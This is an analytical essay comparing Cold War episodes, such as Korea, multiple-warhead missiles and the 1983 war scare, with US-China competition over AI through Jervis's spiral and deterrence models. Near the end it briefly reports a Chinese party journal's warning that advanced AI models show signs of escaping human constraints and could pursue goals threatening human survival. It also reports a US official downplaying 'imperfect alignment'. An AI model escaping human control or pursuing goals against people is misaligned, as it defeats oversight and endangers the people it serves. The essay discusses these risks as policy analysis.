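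When North Korea invaded the South, President Truman thought of the 1930s. He later wrote, in a passage quoted in the official history of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the American armed services), that he felt certain that if South Korea fell, communist leaders would be "emboldened to override nations closer to our own shores". Within a week of the invasion, he had committed American air, sea and ground forces.

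Officials in Washington disagreed about what the attack showed about Soviet intentions. The National Security Council's staff thought it did not show that Moscow wanted a general war. The Joint Chiefs replied that the staff had underestimated the danger, and that a series of limited attacks might be a prelude to a third world war. NSC 68, that spring's secret policy paper calling for rapid rearmament, had placed the greatest danger in 1954. American military intelligence now expected it between 1951 and 1953. British analysts doubted that Moscow would risk a general war before 1955.

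By April 1951 Truman had adopted the more alarming view, telling Congress in a letter that Korea was "only part of the Kremlin strategy to achieve world domination" (Truman Library, 1951). Stalin had approved the invasion because he hoped to avoid a war with the United States, but Truman took it as proof that Soviet rulers would push the world to the brink of war.

The invasion transformed the American military budget. Seven weeks earlier, Truman had told reporters that the next year's defense budget would be smaller than the current one.

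| Fiscal year | Before the invasion | After the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| 1951 | $12.3 billion initially requested | $43.0 billion appropriated by January 1951 |
| 1952 | $12.2 billion tentative ceiling | $60.7 billion requested in April 1951 |

Most of this money was not for Korea. Truman told Congress that the 1952 request was mainly meant to prepare for all-out war. Secretary of State Dean Acheson later doubted that the United States would have expanded its forces so much if the Russians had not been "stupid enough" to instigate the attack.

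### China enters the war

That autumn American and allied forces defeated the North Korean army and crossed the 38th parallel. Stalin asked Mao to send troops. Mao had planned to help in this situation, but he now refused, warning in *Ciphered Telegram No. 25199* (1950) of "extremely serious consequences". His army was very poorly equipped, and he had no confidence that it could beat the Americans.

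Stalin wrote back that the United States was not ready for a big war. If one came anyway, he argued, China and the Soviet Union should not fear it, because together they were stronger than America and Britain, and it was better to fight before Japan rearmed. Stalin was less ready for a world war than this letter suggests. When Mao still hesitated, Stalin told Kim to evacuate his forces to China or the Soviet Union. He was willing to lose North Korea, and the buffer he had wanted, to keep his own army out of the fighting.

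Mao changed his mind that same day, October 13. Roshchin, the Soviet ambassador, reported his reasons to Moscow (*Ciphered Telegram, Roshchin to Filippov (Stalin)*, 1950). Mao said that if American troops reached the border, northeastern China would face a "constant menace". He also needed Soviet weapons and Stalin's trust, so fear was probably not his only motive. But the fear was real. The Americans had come to Korea to stop an aggressor, and their advance toward the Yalu River frightened China into the war. Van Evera has argued that American leaders did not realize how strongly China would react to the advance.

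Stalin then sent aircraft and tanks to China, but forbade the Chinese to use them at the front. From November he let Soviet fighter pilots protect bases and bridges near the border, but did not let them chase American planes over enemy territory, where a captured pilot could have exposed the Soviet role.

### Was Stalin's attack a failure of deterrence?

The deterrence model explains the invasion of South Korea well. Stalin refused permission to invade while he expected the Americans to fight, and gave it when he thought they probably would not. Weathersby concludes that he treated American restraint in China and Korea as a weakness to exploit, and that he "could only be deterred". His wish for a buffer complicates this explanation, but he already had one in North Korea, and the invasion put it at risk. Jervis finds that a need for security explains the decision even less well than it explains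 Stalin's pressure on Iran and Turkey.

Stalin may have wanted the United States to enter the Korean War. In *Did Stalin Lure the United States into the Korean War?*, Donggil Kim and Stueck disagree about a letter he sent two months after the invasion to Klement Gottwald, the president of Czechoslovakia. Stalin wrote that the war was distracting the Americans from Europe, and that if they ended up fighting China too, they would be incapable of a third world war in the near future. Kim infers that Stalin had wanted American intervention all along. If so, a clear American promise to defend South Korea would not have deterred him, and the deterrence model would fail here.

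William Stueck replies that Stalin was reassuring a nervous ally and presenting a miscalculation as a plan. Stalin had told Kim Il Sung that the war must be quick so the Americans would not have time to react. His precautions before the invasion also make more sense if he hoped the United States would stay out.

The American buildup is harder to classify than either the invasion or China's entry. If deterrence was the only way to restrain Stalin, it made sense for the United States to become stronger. But Truman's justification for the buildup went well beyond the evidence, and the buildup frightened Moscow. The Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin wrote that by the early 1950s Stalin saw American plans as preparations for an unprovoked, all-out war. Jervis thinks this fear did more to make Stalin cautious than to make him belligerent. The Soviet Union did begin its own buildup in 1950 and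 1951, as the spiral model would predict, but it did not respond with another attack like the one in Korea.

### Missile defenses and multiple warheads

By the mid-1960s, either superpower could devastate the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Each then worried about losing this ability to retaliate. The main steps were:

1. In the mid-1960s the Soviet Union was building a system of interceptor missiles around Moscow. American planners feared that it would grow into a national shield.
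2. In 1967 the United States announced a limited missile defense of its own, which it said was mainly for use against China.
3. In 1968 it tested a missile with several warheads, each of which could hit a different target. These missiles, known as MIRVs, could overwhelm a defense because one missile presented it with several targets. The United States began to deploy them in 1970.
4. In May 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each side to two defensive sites with 100 interceptors each. In 1974 they reduced this to one site each. A separate agreement froze the number of missile launchers, but not the number of warheads.
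5. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union deployed its own multiple-warhead missiles, some of them much larger than the American ones.

The number of warheads then rose far faster than the number of missiles. The United States kept 1,054 land-based missiles through most of the 1970s, but it put three warheads on 550 of them, which raised the total to 2,154 warheads. Soviet warheads on land-based missiles rose from about 1,500 in 1972 to almost 6,000 in 1982, and those on submarines rose from about 500 to about 1,500.

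An example with invented numbers shows why this could make both sides less safe. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy a silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fires everything destroys only 500 missiles and has none left, while the other side still has 500. With three warheads per missile, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 of the other side's missiles with 667 of its own and keep 333. Each side then has a reason to fire first in a crisis, before it loses its missiles. Submarines made the real situation much less dangerous, because neither side could expect to find and sink all of the other's.

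Glaser (2004), in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, judges such a buildup by whether it was the best way for the state to protect itself, given its situation. If it was, the buildup may be justified even if it leads to an arms race; otherwise, it makes the state less secure.

The American warheads look like a mistake by this standard, at least after 1972. The treaty kept Soviet defenses so small that the United States no longer needed thousands of extra warheads to penetrate them. It could keep some as insurance in case Moscow broke the treaty, but large-scale deployment gave the Soviet Union a strong reason to follow. Once it did, its heavy missiles threatened American silos. Both countries had paid for new weapons, and both had more reason to fear an attack on their existing land-based missiles.

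According to Jervis, this competition caused conflict as well as reflecting it. On both sides, the political influence of the armed forces reinforced the fear of falling behind. He thinks more empathy and ingenuity could have brought the two sides closer to what they both wanted.

Supporters of a tougher policy could reply that the United States should have wanted Soviet missiles to be vulnerable because it had promised to defend Western Europe, with nuclear weapons if necessary. That promise was more believable if an American first strike could destroy much of the Soviet arsenal and so limit the damage to American cities. Jervis's *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* quotes the strategist Colin Gray, who argued that the United States could not accept a nuclear balance so stable that it ruled out striking first. In the spiral model, however, the ability to strike first frightens the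 other side into striking first itself.

Jervis answered that the promise to Europe did not depend on Soviet missiles being vulnerable. Any war in Europe might escalate to a nuclear one even if neither government wanted that. Soviet leaders who were confident of winning a conventional war would still have to consider this risk.

A different objection is that the Soviet Union would have built the warheads whatever the United States did. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), a think tank that supports strong American nuclear forces, looked for cases in which American restraint had led rivals to show restraint and found "virtually no empirical evidence" of this. The 1970s seem to support its view. The United States built one defensive site in North Dakota and closed it within months, yet Soviet warheads multiplied.

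But the United States was restrained only about defenses. It was adding warheads throughout those years, and Soviet leaders could have been reacting to that. A better test would be whether they decided to build multiple-warhead missiles before or after they learned of the American program. A contributor to South Asian Voices' *SAV Review Series* calls for this kind of research, asking whether the Soviet political decision to deploy the weapons came before the technology was ready. Until historians settle the point, the spiral model fits best, but the Soviet program may have advanced independently of American actions.

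The treaty also shows that a spiral can stop for one kind of weapon while continuing for another. Each side accepted that its cities would remain exposed, which removed one reason for the other to build more missiles. President Reagan reopened the question of defending cities in March 1983 with the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to develop a shield against missiles.

### Soviet armies in Europe

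American officials saw the large Soviet army in Eastern Europe as a sign of aggressive aims. According to *Excerpts from NSC-68*, the Soviet Union had armed forces "far in excess of those necessary to defend its national territory", which let it coerce other countries in peacetime. Truman repeated the point to Congress in 1951.

The claim was true, but Soviet leaders wanted to hold more than their own country. They needed troops to keep communist governments in power in Eastern Europe, and they used those troops against East German protesters in 1953, Hungarians in 1956 and Czechoslovaks in 1968. People in those countries had good reason to see the Soviet army as aggressive. Western Europeans had to judge whether it would go any further.

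The best evidence that Soviet leaders were not waiting for a chance to invade is their response to an amendment Senator Mike Mansfield proposed in 1971. It would have forced the withdrawal of many American troops from Europe, which an aggressor would have welcomed. Instead, Leonid Brezhnev offered talks on reductions by both sides, which gave Mansfield's opponents a strong argument against withdrawing unilaterally. Jervis takes the offer as a sign that Brezhnev saw dangers as well as opportunities in an American departure. One danger was presumably that West Germany would feel it had to arm itself more heavily.

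American officials did not really expect an invasion either. Jervis writes that most thought it quite easy to deter, and that they never saw a Soviet leader as another Hitler, willing to gamble his life and regime. They worried more vaguely that Moscow would intimidate Western Europe into neutrality. But no responsible government could ignore an army that had trained to attack it, so each side's preparations gave the other reason to prepare:

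1. The Soviet Union kept an army large enough to control Eastern Europe and planned to fight any war on its enemies' territory.
2. NATO did not want to pay for an army that could match it, so it threatened to use nuclear weapons first if it was losing.
3. The threat was hard to believe once the Soviet Union could retaliate against American cities. The United States therefore developed more ways to use nuclear weapons on a limited scale and against Soviet forces.
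4. Soviet planners could see this as preparation for a first strike. It gave them more reason to plan a fast advance that would overrun NATO's nuclear weapons early in a war.

The last round of this competition began in the late 1970s, when the Soviet Union deployed a new missile, the SS-20, within range of Western Europe, and NATO decided to station American missiles there that could reach Soviet territory.

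Jervis thinks the Soviet Union would have been better off adopting a defensive posture long before Gorbachev's cuts. Its leaders had no plan to start a war, so the spiral model explains the arms competition in Europe better than the deterrence model does.

### Africa and Afghanistan, 1975–1980

In 1975 the Soviet Union armed one side in Angola's civil war and supported the Cuban troops who came to fight for that side. In 1977 and 1978 it did much the same for Ethiopia against Somalia. In December 1979 it invaded Afghanistan. Many Americans thought these moves showed that the Soviet Union was growing bolder and expanding outward, and that its next goal was probably the oil of the Persian Gulf.

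Soviet leaders do not seem to have had any such plan. Dobrynin recalled that every African case had its own local causes, but that Soviet policy rested on "a simple but primitive idea of international solidarity". Mikhail Suslov, the party's leading ideologist, told colleagues that the collapse of the colonial empires was historically inevitable and not Moscow's doing.

Soviet leaders also saw an opportunity. The United States had just lost in Vietnam, and Congress cut off secret aid to the forces fighting Moscow's allies in Angola. Jervis points out that most Third World conflicts carried little risk of a direct clash between the superpowers, so they had less reason to cooperate there than in Europe. The deterrence model fits a state that advances where it expects little resistance. But taking low-risk gains is weak evidence of a state's aims, and Washington was seeking such gains too. Kissinger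 wrote that a principal purpose of American policy in the Middle East during détente was to reduce Soviet influence, just as the Soviets were trying to reduce America's.

Firmer American opposition in Angola might have made Moscow more cautious in Ethiopia, but it might also have convinced Soviet leaders that Washington would never treat them as equals. The evidence is too limited to show which effect would have been stronger, so the deterrence model fits the African episodes only slightly better than the spiral model does.

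In Afghanistan, by contrast, Soviet leaders were trying to avoid a loss. Communists had seized power there in 1978 and soon faced a rebellion. In March 1979 the Politburo turned down their request for Soviet troops. By December the government was weaker, and Moscow distrusted its new leader, Hafizullah Amin. Soviet forces invaded that month, killed Amin and replaced him. Jervis concludes that the aim was to save a faltering client government, not to prepare for further expansion.

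President Carter reacted as if further Soviet advances were likely. In January 1980 he asked the Senate to delay a vote on a nuclear arms treaty and warned that the United States would use force, if necessary, to keep any outside power from controlling the Persian Gulf. Soviet troops were now closer to the Gulf, and losing its oil would have done the West enormous harm, so even a small chance of a further advance justified some precautions. But Carter's reading of Soviet aims was probably wrong. Each side thought it was protecting something it already had, and each saw the other as advancing. The spiral model fits this exchange better, even though Moscow had gained its Afghan client only the year before.

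### The war scare of 1983

In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, started a program to watch for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. It was called RYaN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Relations were especially bad by autumn 1983. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board, and the new American missiles were due to arrive in West Germany in late November.

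Earlier that month, NATO held an exercise called Able Archer 83, in which headquarters staff practiced the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) describes the scenario. In the scenario, fighting between the superpowers' allies began in Yemen and spread to Syria and Iran. Soviet forces then went on the offensive, and Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway fell. NATO's planners had, in effect, assumed that the deterrence model was true, but the Soviets might have seen the exercise as a rival rehearsing a nuclear attack.

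American intelligence analysts disagreed at the time about how frightened Moscow was, and in 1984 the CIA played down the danger. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reviewed the evidence and took the danger much more seriously. In its top-secret report, which the National Security Archive (2015) later obtained, the board concluded that the United States might inadvertently have put its relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger" during the exercise.

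The board relied heavily on what Soviet forces did. According to the National Security Archive, it called the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact's response "unparalleled in scale". It thought some Soviet forces were preparing to strike first or to counterattack if NATO used the Able Archer exercise as cover for a real attack. The National Security Archive (2013) found at least four elements in Able Archer that earlier exercises lacked, although skeptics had called it too routine to frighten anyone.

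The historian Simon Miles rejects most of this account. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), he argues that RYaN was "nowhere near operational" during Able Archer, so it could not have set off a panic. He also found that the Warsaw Pact observed the exercise calmly.

The two sets of evidence conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. Armed forces may prepare for an attack that they consider very unlikely, because being caught unready would be much worse than preparing needlessly. Unusual military activity is therefore only weak evidence that Soviet leaders expected war that week. But an unfinished warning system does not show that they felt safe, since the KGB would hardly have started one if its leaders had seen no danger.

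The board also believed that Soviet leaders had come to see the United States as seeking an advantage over them, according to The World's *Declassified document shows how close US and Soviet Union came nuclear war* (2015). That general fear is enough for a spiral, and Soviet leaders could have held it even if Miles is right about November 1983. The case for it is fairly good, and much stronger than the case that Moscow came close to launching a preemptive attack.

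The scare may have mattered most for its effect on Reagan. According to documents posted by the National Security Archive, he concluded that "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat", and he wanted to meet the Soviet leaders to find out. Governments in a spiral usually fail to consider that the other side may be afraid of them. To consider it, Reagan needed only enough evidence to doubt that his peaceful intentions were obvious to the Soviets, not proof that they had expected an attack.

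### When did fear produce restraint?

In these episodes, fear sometimes led states to arm, as the spiral model predicts, and sometimes made leaders more careful. Which response it produced seems to have depended on how close war was. Officials who feared a war several years away asked for more weapons, as the Americans did in 1950 and both sides did in the 1970s. Leaders who thought their next step might start a war usually held back, as Stalin did when he kept his army out of Korea.

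The Cuban missile crisis is the clearest example. At its height, a Soviet officer in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane against Moscow's wishes. This convinced Kennedy that the situation was too dangerous to continue. He secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, although Jervis thinks he probably did not have to. Khrushchev could probably have insisted on a public promise, but did not.

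China's entry into the Korean War is the main exception. Fear restrains a leader only if holding back looks safer than acting, and Mao feared a permanent American army on his border more than he feared war with the United States.

| Episode | Model the evidence favors | Confidence | What fear produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea's invasion, 1950 | Deterrence model | Fairly high | Restraint: Stalin kept Soviet troops out |
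| American buildup, 1950–51 | Elements of both | Moderate | Buildup in the United States; buildup but also caution in Moscow |
| China's entry into Korea, 1950 | Spiral model | Fairly high | War, after some hesitation |
| Multiple warheads and missile defenses | Spiral model | Moderate | Buildup of warheads; restraint on defenses after 1972 |
| Soviet armies in Europe | Spiral model | Fairly high | Buildup on both sides |
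| Angola and Ethiopia, 1975–78 | Deterrence model, slightly | Low | Little restraint, because neither side expected a direct clash |
| Afghanistan, 1979–80 | Spiral model | Moderate | A Soviet invasion, then American military preparations |
| War scare, 1983 | Spiral model | Moderate on general Soviet fear; low on fear of imminent attack | Possibly higher Soviet readiness; greater American interest in talks |

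## Does the US-China competition over AI fit either model?

Historians can check their guesses about Cold War aims against records that were once secret, but nobody outside the US and Chinese governments has such records for the competition over AI. Analysts today have to rely on public statements, spending, military programs and each side's reactions to the other, much like the scholars who studied the Cold War through newspapers.

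Much of the argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any mental task as well as a capable person, and superintelligence, which would be far more capable.

### Is it an arms race?

American officials often describe the competition with China over AI as an arms race. In a clip played on the Brookings podcast episode *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race."

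Paul Scharre, an analyst of military technology, rejected the "arms race" label in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a weapon such as a missile. Scharre thought its most important long-run benefits to a country might come from civilian uses.

Scharre also applied Michael Wallace's definition of an "arms race", which covers only rivals whose military spending grows abnormally fast because of their rivalry. Wallace considered growth of 4 or 5 percent a year normal, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10 percent and can reach 25 percent. By one estimate, the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, or 0.7 percent of its budget. Even doubling that would have raised the budget by less than 1 percent. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share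 at roughly 1 percent and described an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to the military that learns to use AI best.

Most scholars seem to agree with him about AI as a whole. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found broad agreement that the overall competition is not an arms race but could include one in military AI. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, think the signs of a military race are already visible, since countries are testing AI in smaller wars and the results are spreading.

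Wallace's test may also miss the spending that matters most. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that four American technology companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Little of that is for weapons, but the armed forces can use many of the resulting AI models. A Chinese planner who counted only the Pentagon's AI budget would badly underestimate American military potential.

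Scharre thought "security dilemma" described the situation better. His main example is the speed of war:

1. One military lets machines make more decisions, because machines react faster than people.
2. Its rival's human commanders cannot keep up, so the rival automates too.
3. Neither side gains a lasting advantage, but both have less control over how a war escalates or ends.

Similarly, automated trading has contributed to sudden crashes in financial markets. Regulators can temporarily halt trading, but states have no regulator above them.

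Scharre also feared that militaries would rush AI into service before testing it properly. He cites the V-22 Osprey aircraft, whose developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people. A funding deadline created the pressure in that case, so the example shows that militaries skip tests but not that foreign rivalry makes them do it.

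In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) object even to the word "race". They argue that the competition has no finish line and that a leader's discoveries soon help its followers. When OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024, it said little about how it had built the model. But the release showed that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson admit that leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, and that an AI that could improve itself might also produce a lasting lead, although they doubt it.

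They add that talk of a race can create one. If both governments invest faster because they believe they are racing, each will see the other's investment as a sign of aggressive intent. In their view, the race metaphor "manufactures" a security dilemma.

### Can a rival tell defense from attack?

How dangerous such a dilemma becomes depends partly on Jervis's two variables, distinguishability and the offense-defense balance.

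Offensive and defensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, note that a single model can do legal work, help a scammer and assist a protein designer on the same day. An inspector would see no change in the model. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Those findings could help a defender repair software or an attacker break into it.

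Jervis's test does not help much for AI. He asked whether a state would still want a weapon if its rival had none. Any country would want AI for its factories and hospitals, so the answer does not show what its military aims are.

Analysts disagree about whether AI favors offense. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe the main fears, which are that AI might help attackers design biological weapons, find the submarines and mobile launchers that a country needs for nuclear retaliation, or build an effective missile shield. James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such schemes and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Others expect espionage to erase any lead quickly. Rendall and colleagues reply that even a mistaken fear of a disarming attack could make governments quick to strike in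 a crisis; European leaders in 1914 also wrongly believed that offense had the advantage.

The other danger is the belief that whoever builds superintelligence first will gain a decisive advantage. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's game, this belief raises both the gain from acting first, *g*, and the loss from being caught unprepared, *l*. With *g* at 0.5 and *l* at 1, peace could survive mistrust of up to 1/3. If leaders come to think that racing ahead of a restrained rival would gain them 0.9 and falling behind would lose them 3, the limit drops to 1/31, or about 3 percent, and few governments trust a rival that much.

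If leaders thought winning was worth more than peaceful coexistence, so that *g* was above 1, no amount of trust would be enough. A government that wanted only safety would then behave just like an expansionist one.

People who expect AI to give one side a decisive advantage should therefore place it in Jervis's doubly dangerous world, where offense has the advantage and offensive weapons are hard to tell from defensive ones. Those who expect short leads and effective countermeasures should place it where he placed most of history, in a world where the weapons are also hard to tell apart but defense has the advantage. In both cases, the two variables indicate only how easily a spiral could start, not what China and the United States want.

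### What does China want?

Some researchers think Americans have largely invented the Chinese side of the race. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage saying that the actual race to AGI is mainly among US-based companies. These claims are useful evidence about who promotes the idea of a race, but they cannot rule out a secret Chinese program. China could also have other expansionist aims without racing to superintelligence.

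Chan bases his view on what China funds and builds. He testified in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are running "several different AI races" rather than trying to reach AGI. He said they are trying to make models cheaper to run, spread them through the economy and abroad, and put them into robots, cars and other machines.

Spending is better evidence of priorities than speeches, but Chan attributes the spending pattern partly to shortages of chips and capital. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest more than $53 billion over three years, a small fraction of what its American competitors are spending. Beijing may therefore appear uninterested in a race to AGI because it lacks the resources for one. Its choices will be better evidence of its intentions if it ever has enough chips to race.

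Not everyone thinks the racing is mostly American. On the Brookings podcast, the former White House adviser David Edelman agreed with Chan that the word "race" oversimplifies matters, but thought the idea was more deeply built into Chinese policy. The Chinese commentator Zhou (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* ("From Technological Change to Global Governance"), describes an escalating "model race" and a narrowing American lead. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Chinese companies are plainly competing near the frontier, but this does not show that the Chinese government hopes to dominate the world with superintelligence, the claim Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes.

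In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"). Qing (2026) warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid self-improvement, AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the China specialist Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on such risks to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

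The essay fits a wider pattern of Chinese concern about the dangers of AI. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers are preparing for some of the dangers that American researchers warn about. The scientist Zeng Yi told People's Daily (2026) that it would be better to slow down a little than to rush into disaster.

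None of this is a costly signal. Qing did not call for a slowdown, and the essay may express only the journal's view. A country that is behind benefits if the country ahead becomes more cautious, so an expansionist China could have published the same warning. Still, a government determined to race whatever the risks would have some reason not to alarm its own officials, so the essay is modest evidence for the spiral reading.

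Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, instead consider China a revisionist power whose plans for the world order conflict with American ones. They expect Beijing to sign AI agreements and then cheat, while American law compels American companies to comply. They also argue that China wants limits on AI because it is behind.

A Chinese plan to cheat would support the deterrence model, but Dodge and Hochberg infer one from China's trade record and from German and Soviet treaty violations, not from Chinese records about AI. Their other argument would apply to any country that was behind, including a frightened one. They disclose that Claude, an AI model, largely wrote their section on the current state of AI, so its details are worth checking against the original reports.

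In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding tool to attack about thirty companies and government agencies, and had broken into roughly four. This shows that the Chinese state is willing to use AI for espionage in peacetime, but frightened states also spy, so the case is consistent with both models.

Military AI is similarly ambiguous. Chan says China's military and security agencies want AI for both defense and offense. *Global AI Governance Is Being Disrupted by Rapid Technological Iteration* (Feng 2026), written from a Shanghai research institute, treats the use of language models in military command systems as an escalating threat, and an American analyst could write the same about China.

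Taiwan is the strongest part of the deterrence case. Dodge and Hochberg say that China is planning an invasion. That doesn't mean it has decided to invade, and Beijing regards unification as a matter of security. But other countries need to deter a government that might use force if it expected small enough losses, whatever its motive.

AI could add fear to that motive, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. In *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025), Paul Triolo warned that if Beijing thought American companies were nearing AGI with Taiwanese chips, it might act against the island when it otherwise would not. The evidence is thin, but it best fits a mixed state that is both ambitious about Taiwan and afraid of falling behind in AI.

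### What does the United States want?

A Chinese analyst who applied the same tests to the United States would find plenty to worry about. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins by describing a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI. According to the Kroc Institute at the University of Notre Dame, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced a strategy in January 2026 to "accelerate America's military AI dominance". Arbel and Tokson report that he also said the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose goals do not quite match its users' goals.

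Many Americans give a defensive reason for wanting to lead in AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both argued that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. The National Security Council reasoned similarly in 1948, when it decided that the United States would be safe only if the Soviet Union became weaker. A policy motivated by fear can still look expansionist to the country it targets.

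American policy has been less single-minded than American rhetoric. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. In early 2025, *The Manhattan Trap* found that this idea had not yet significantly influenced military or industrial policy, and that most American politicians simply wanted to keep a general technological lead. Washington has also repeatedly loosened its limits on chip sales to China, which a government seeking dominance above all else would be unlikely to do.

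Domestic politics explains some of the rhetoric. Edelman thinks American officials often invoke a race with China to justify policies they have already chosen. Advertisements supporting a ban on state AI laws, for example, used the line "we can't let China get the upper hand." Dean Acheson likewise had American senators in mind when he suggested that only the guilty need fear NATO. Officials in Beijing hear this rhetoric too, and cannot be sure it is meant for voters.

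### The chip controls

The export controls on AI chips are the best case for comparing the models, because each side took actions that outsiders can observe.

In fall 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, tied advanced computing to national security in a speech. That October the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and it tightened the rules in 2023 and again later. According to Triolo's Cairo Review essay, officials justified the controls by citing military uses, such as supercomputers that model weapons, but also meant to slow China's progress in AI.

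As a critic of the controls, Triolo might emphasize their less defensive aim. But Chan, who supports selective controls, also says they are meant both to keep American technology out of China's military and to keep American models ahead. Because hospitals and armies use the same chips, the United States could not pursue the first aim without also holding back Chinese companies.

Chinese official media describe the controls as an attempt to keep China down. Writing for the state news agency Xinhua, Zhang (2026) said in *全球亟须加快完善人工智能治理体系* ("The World Urgently Needs Better AI Governance") that a few developed countries were building technical barriers to preserve a monopoly. Qing blamed repeated export controls for falling trust between the great powers and for blocking cooperation on military AI. *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* ("Building a Fair Global AI Governance System Together"), a 2026 follow-up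 in Qiushi, urged countries to oppose putting one's own security above that of others. This is close to Jervis's account of the security dilemma, except that it puts all the blame on one side.

Such complaints are also propaganda, so China's spending is better evidence. Chan says that the controls "sent shockwaves" through the party-state and made self-sufficiency in chips a priority across the whole supply chain. Chinese chipmakers and their partners aim to increase advanced production from 20,000 to 100,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) within two years. China also retaliated by restricting exports of rare earths and other critical minerals.

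| Event | Spiral model | Deterrence model |
|---|---|---|
| The United States restricts chips from October 2022 | It is protecting itself, but underestimates how threatening this looks | It is denying an ambitious rival the means to expand |
| China speeds up its chip program | A frightened state is escaping a dangerous dependence | China is pursuing a lead it already wanted |
| China restricts critical minerals | It hopes to discourage further controls | It is testing whether pressure brings concessions |
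| The United States allows some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips | This could reassure Beijing | This could encourage Beijing to demand more |

The timing partly supports each model. China announced in 2014 that it wanted to lead every major part of the chip industry by 2030, so the October 2022 controls cannot have created that ambition. But Chan says that American restrictions, beginning with those on the Chinese company Huawei under the first Trump administration, "kicked China's semiconductor efforts into high gear." Nvidia supplied at least 90 percent of China's AI chips before 2023, while Chinese companies supplied 41 percent in 2025. Part of that change happened simply because the controls kept Nvidia's best chips out of China.

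The sequence looks more like a security dilemma than a spiral built on misperception. The United States did want to slow Chinese AI, so Beijing did not badly misread the controls, and a clearer explanation from Washington would not have removed China's grievance. Like Admiral Tirpitz, American officials knew they were putting pressure on a rival but may have underestimated how hard that rival would work to escape it.

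Chan thinks the export controls have slowed Chinese AI for now but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the long run. They could therefore be a good decision if the next few years decide the competition, but a mistake if it lasts longer.

The H200 sales have not yet tested how China responds to concessions. Official Chinese writers were still complaining about technology barriers in July and November 2026, but they had good reason to, since the United States still restricted the most advanced chips.

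### Where the Cold War comparison fails

Governments decided how many missiles the superpowers built, but private companies are making many of the most important decisions about AI. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* points out that these companies are driven by profit and that the leading ones do not build weapons. They also compete with each other. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to take the lead. American companies would therefore have reason to hurry even if China stopped competing.

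Governments' limited control over AI companies weakens both models, which assume that a government can slow down once it feels safe or back off once it meets resistance. Beijing probably has more control over its companies than Washington does, since state planning drives much of Chinese AI. Zhou sees a deep conflict within the American government over who controls AI, and notes that the Pentagon has labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk".

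The two countries are also much more closely connected than the superpowers were. China bought most of its AI chips from an American company. American startups now build on free Chinese models, and Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on a model from Alibaba. Chinese companies have learned from American models too, sometimes without permission. Anthropic says three of these companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

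These ties give both countries something to lose from a complete break, but they also let each side hurt the other without building weapons, as the chip and mineral restrictions show. A Cold War analyst could learn a lot by counting tanks, but an analyst today also has to decide whether a trade rule is meant to protect a country or to weaken its rival.

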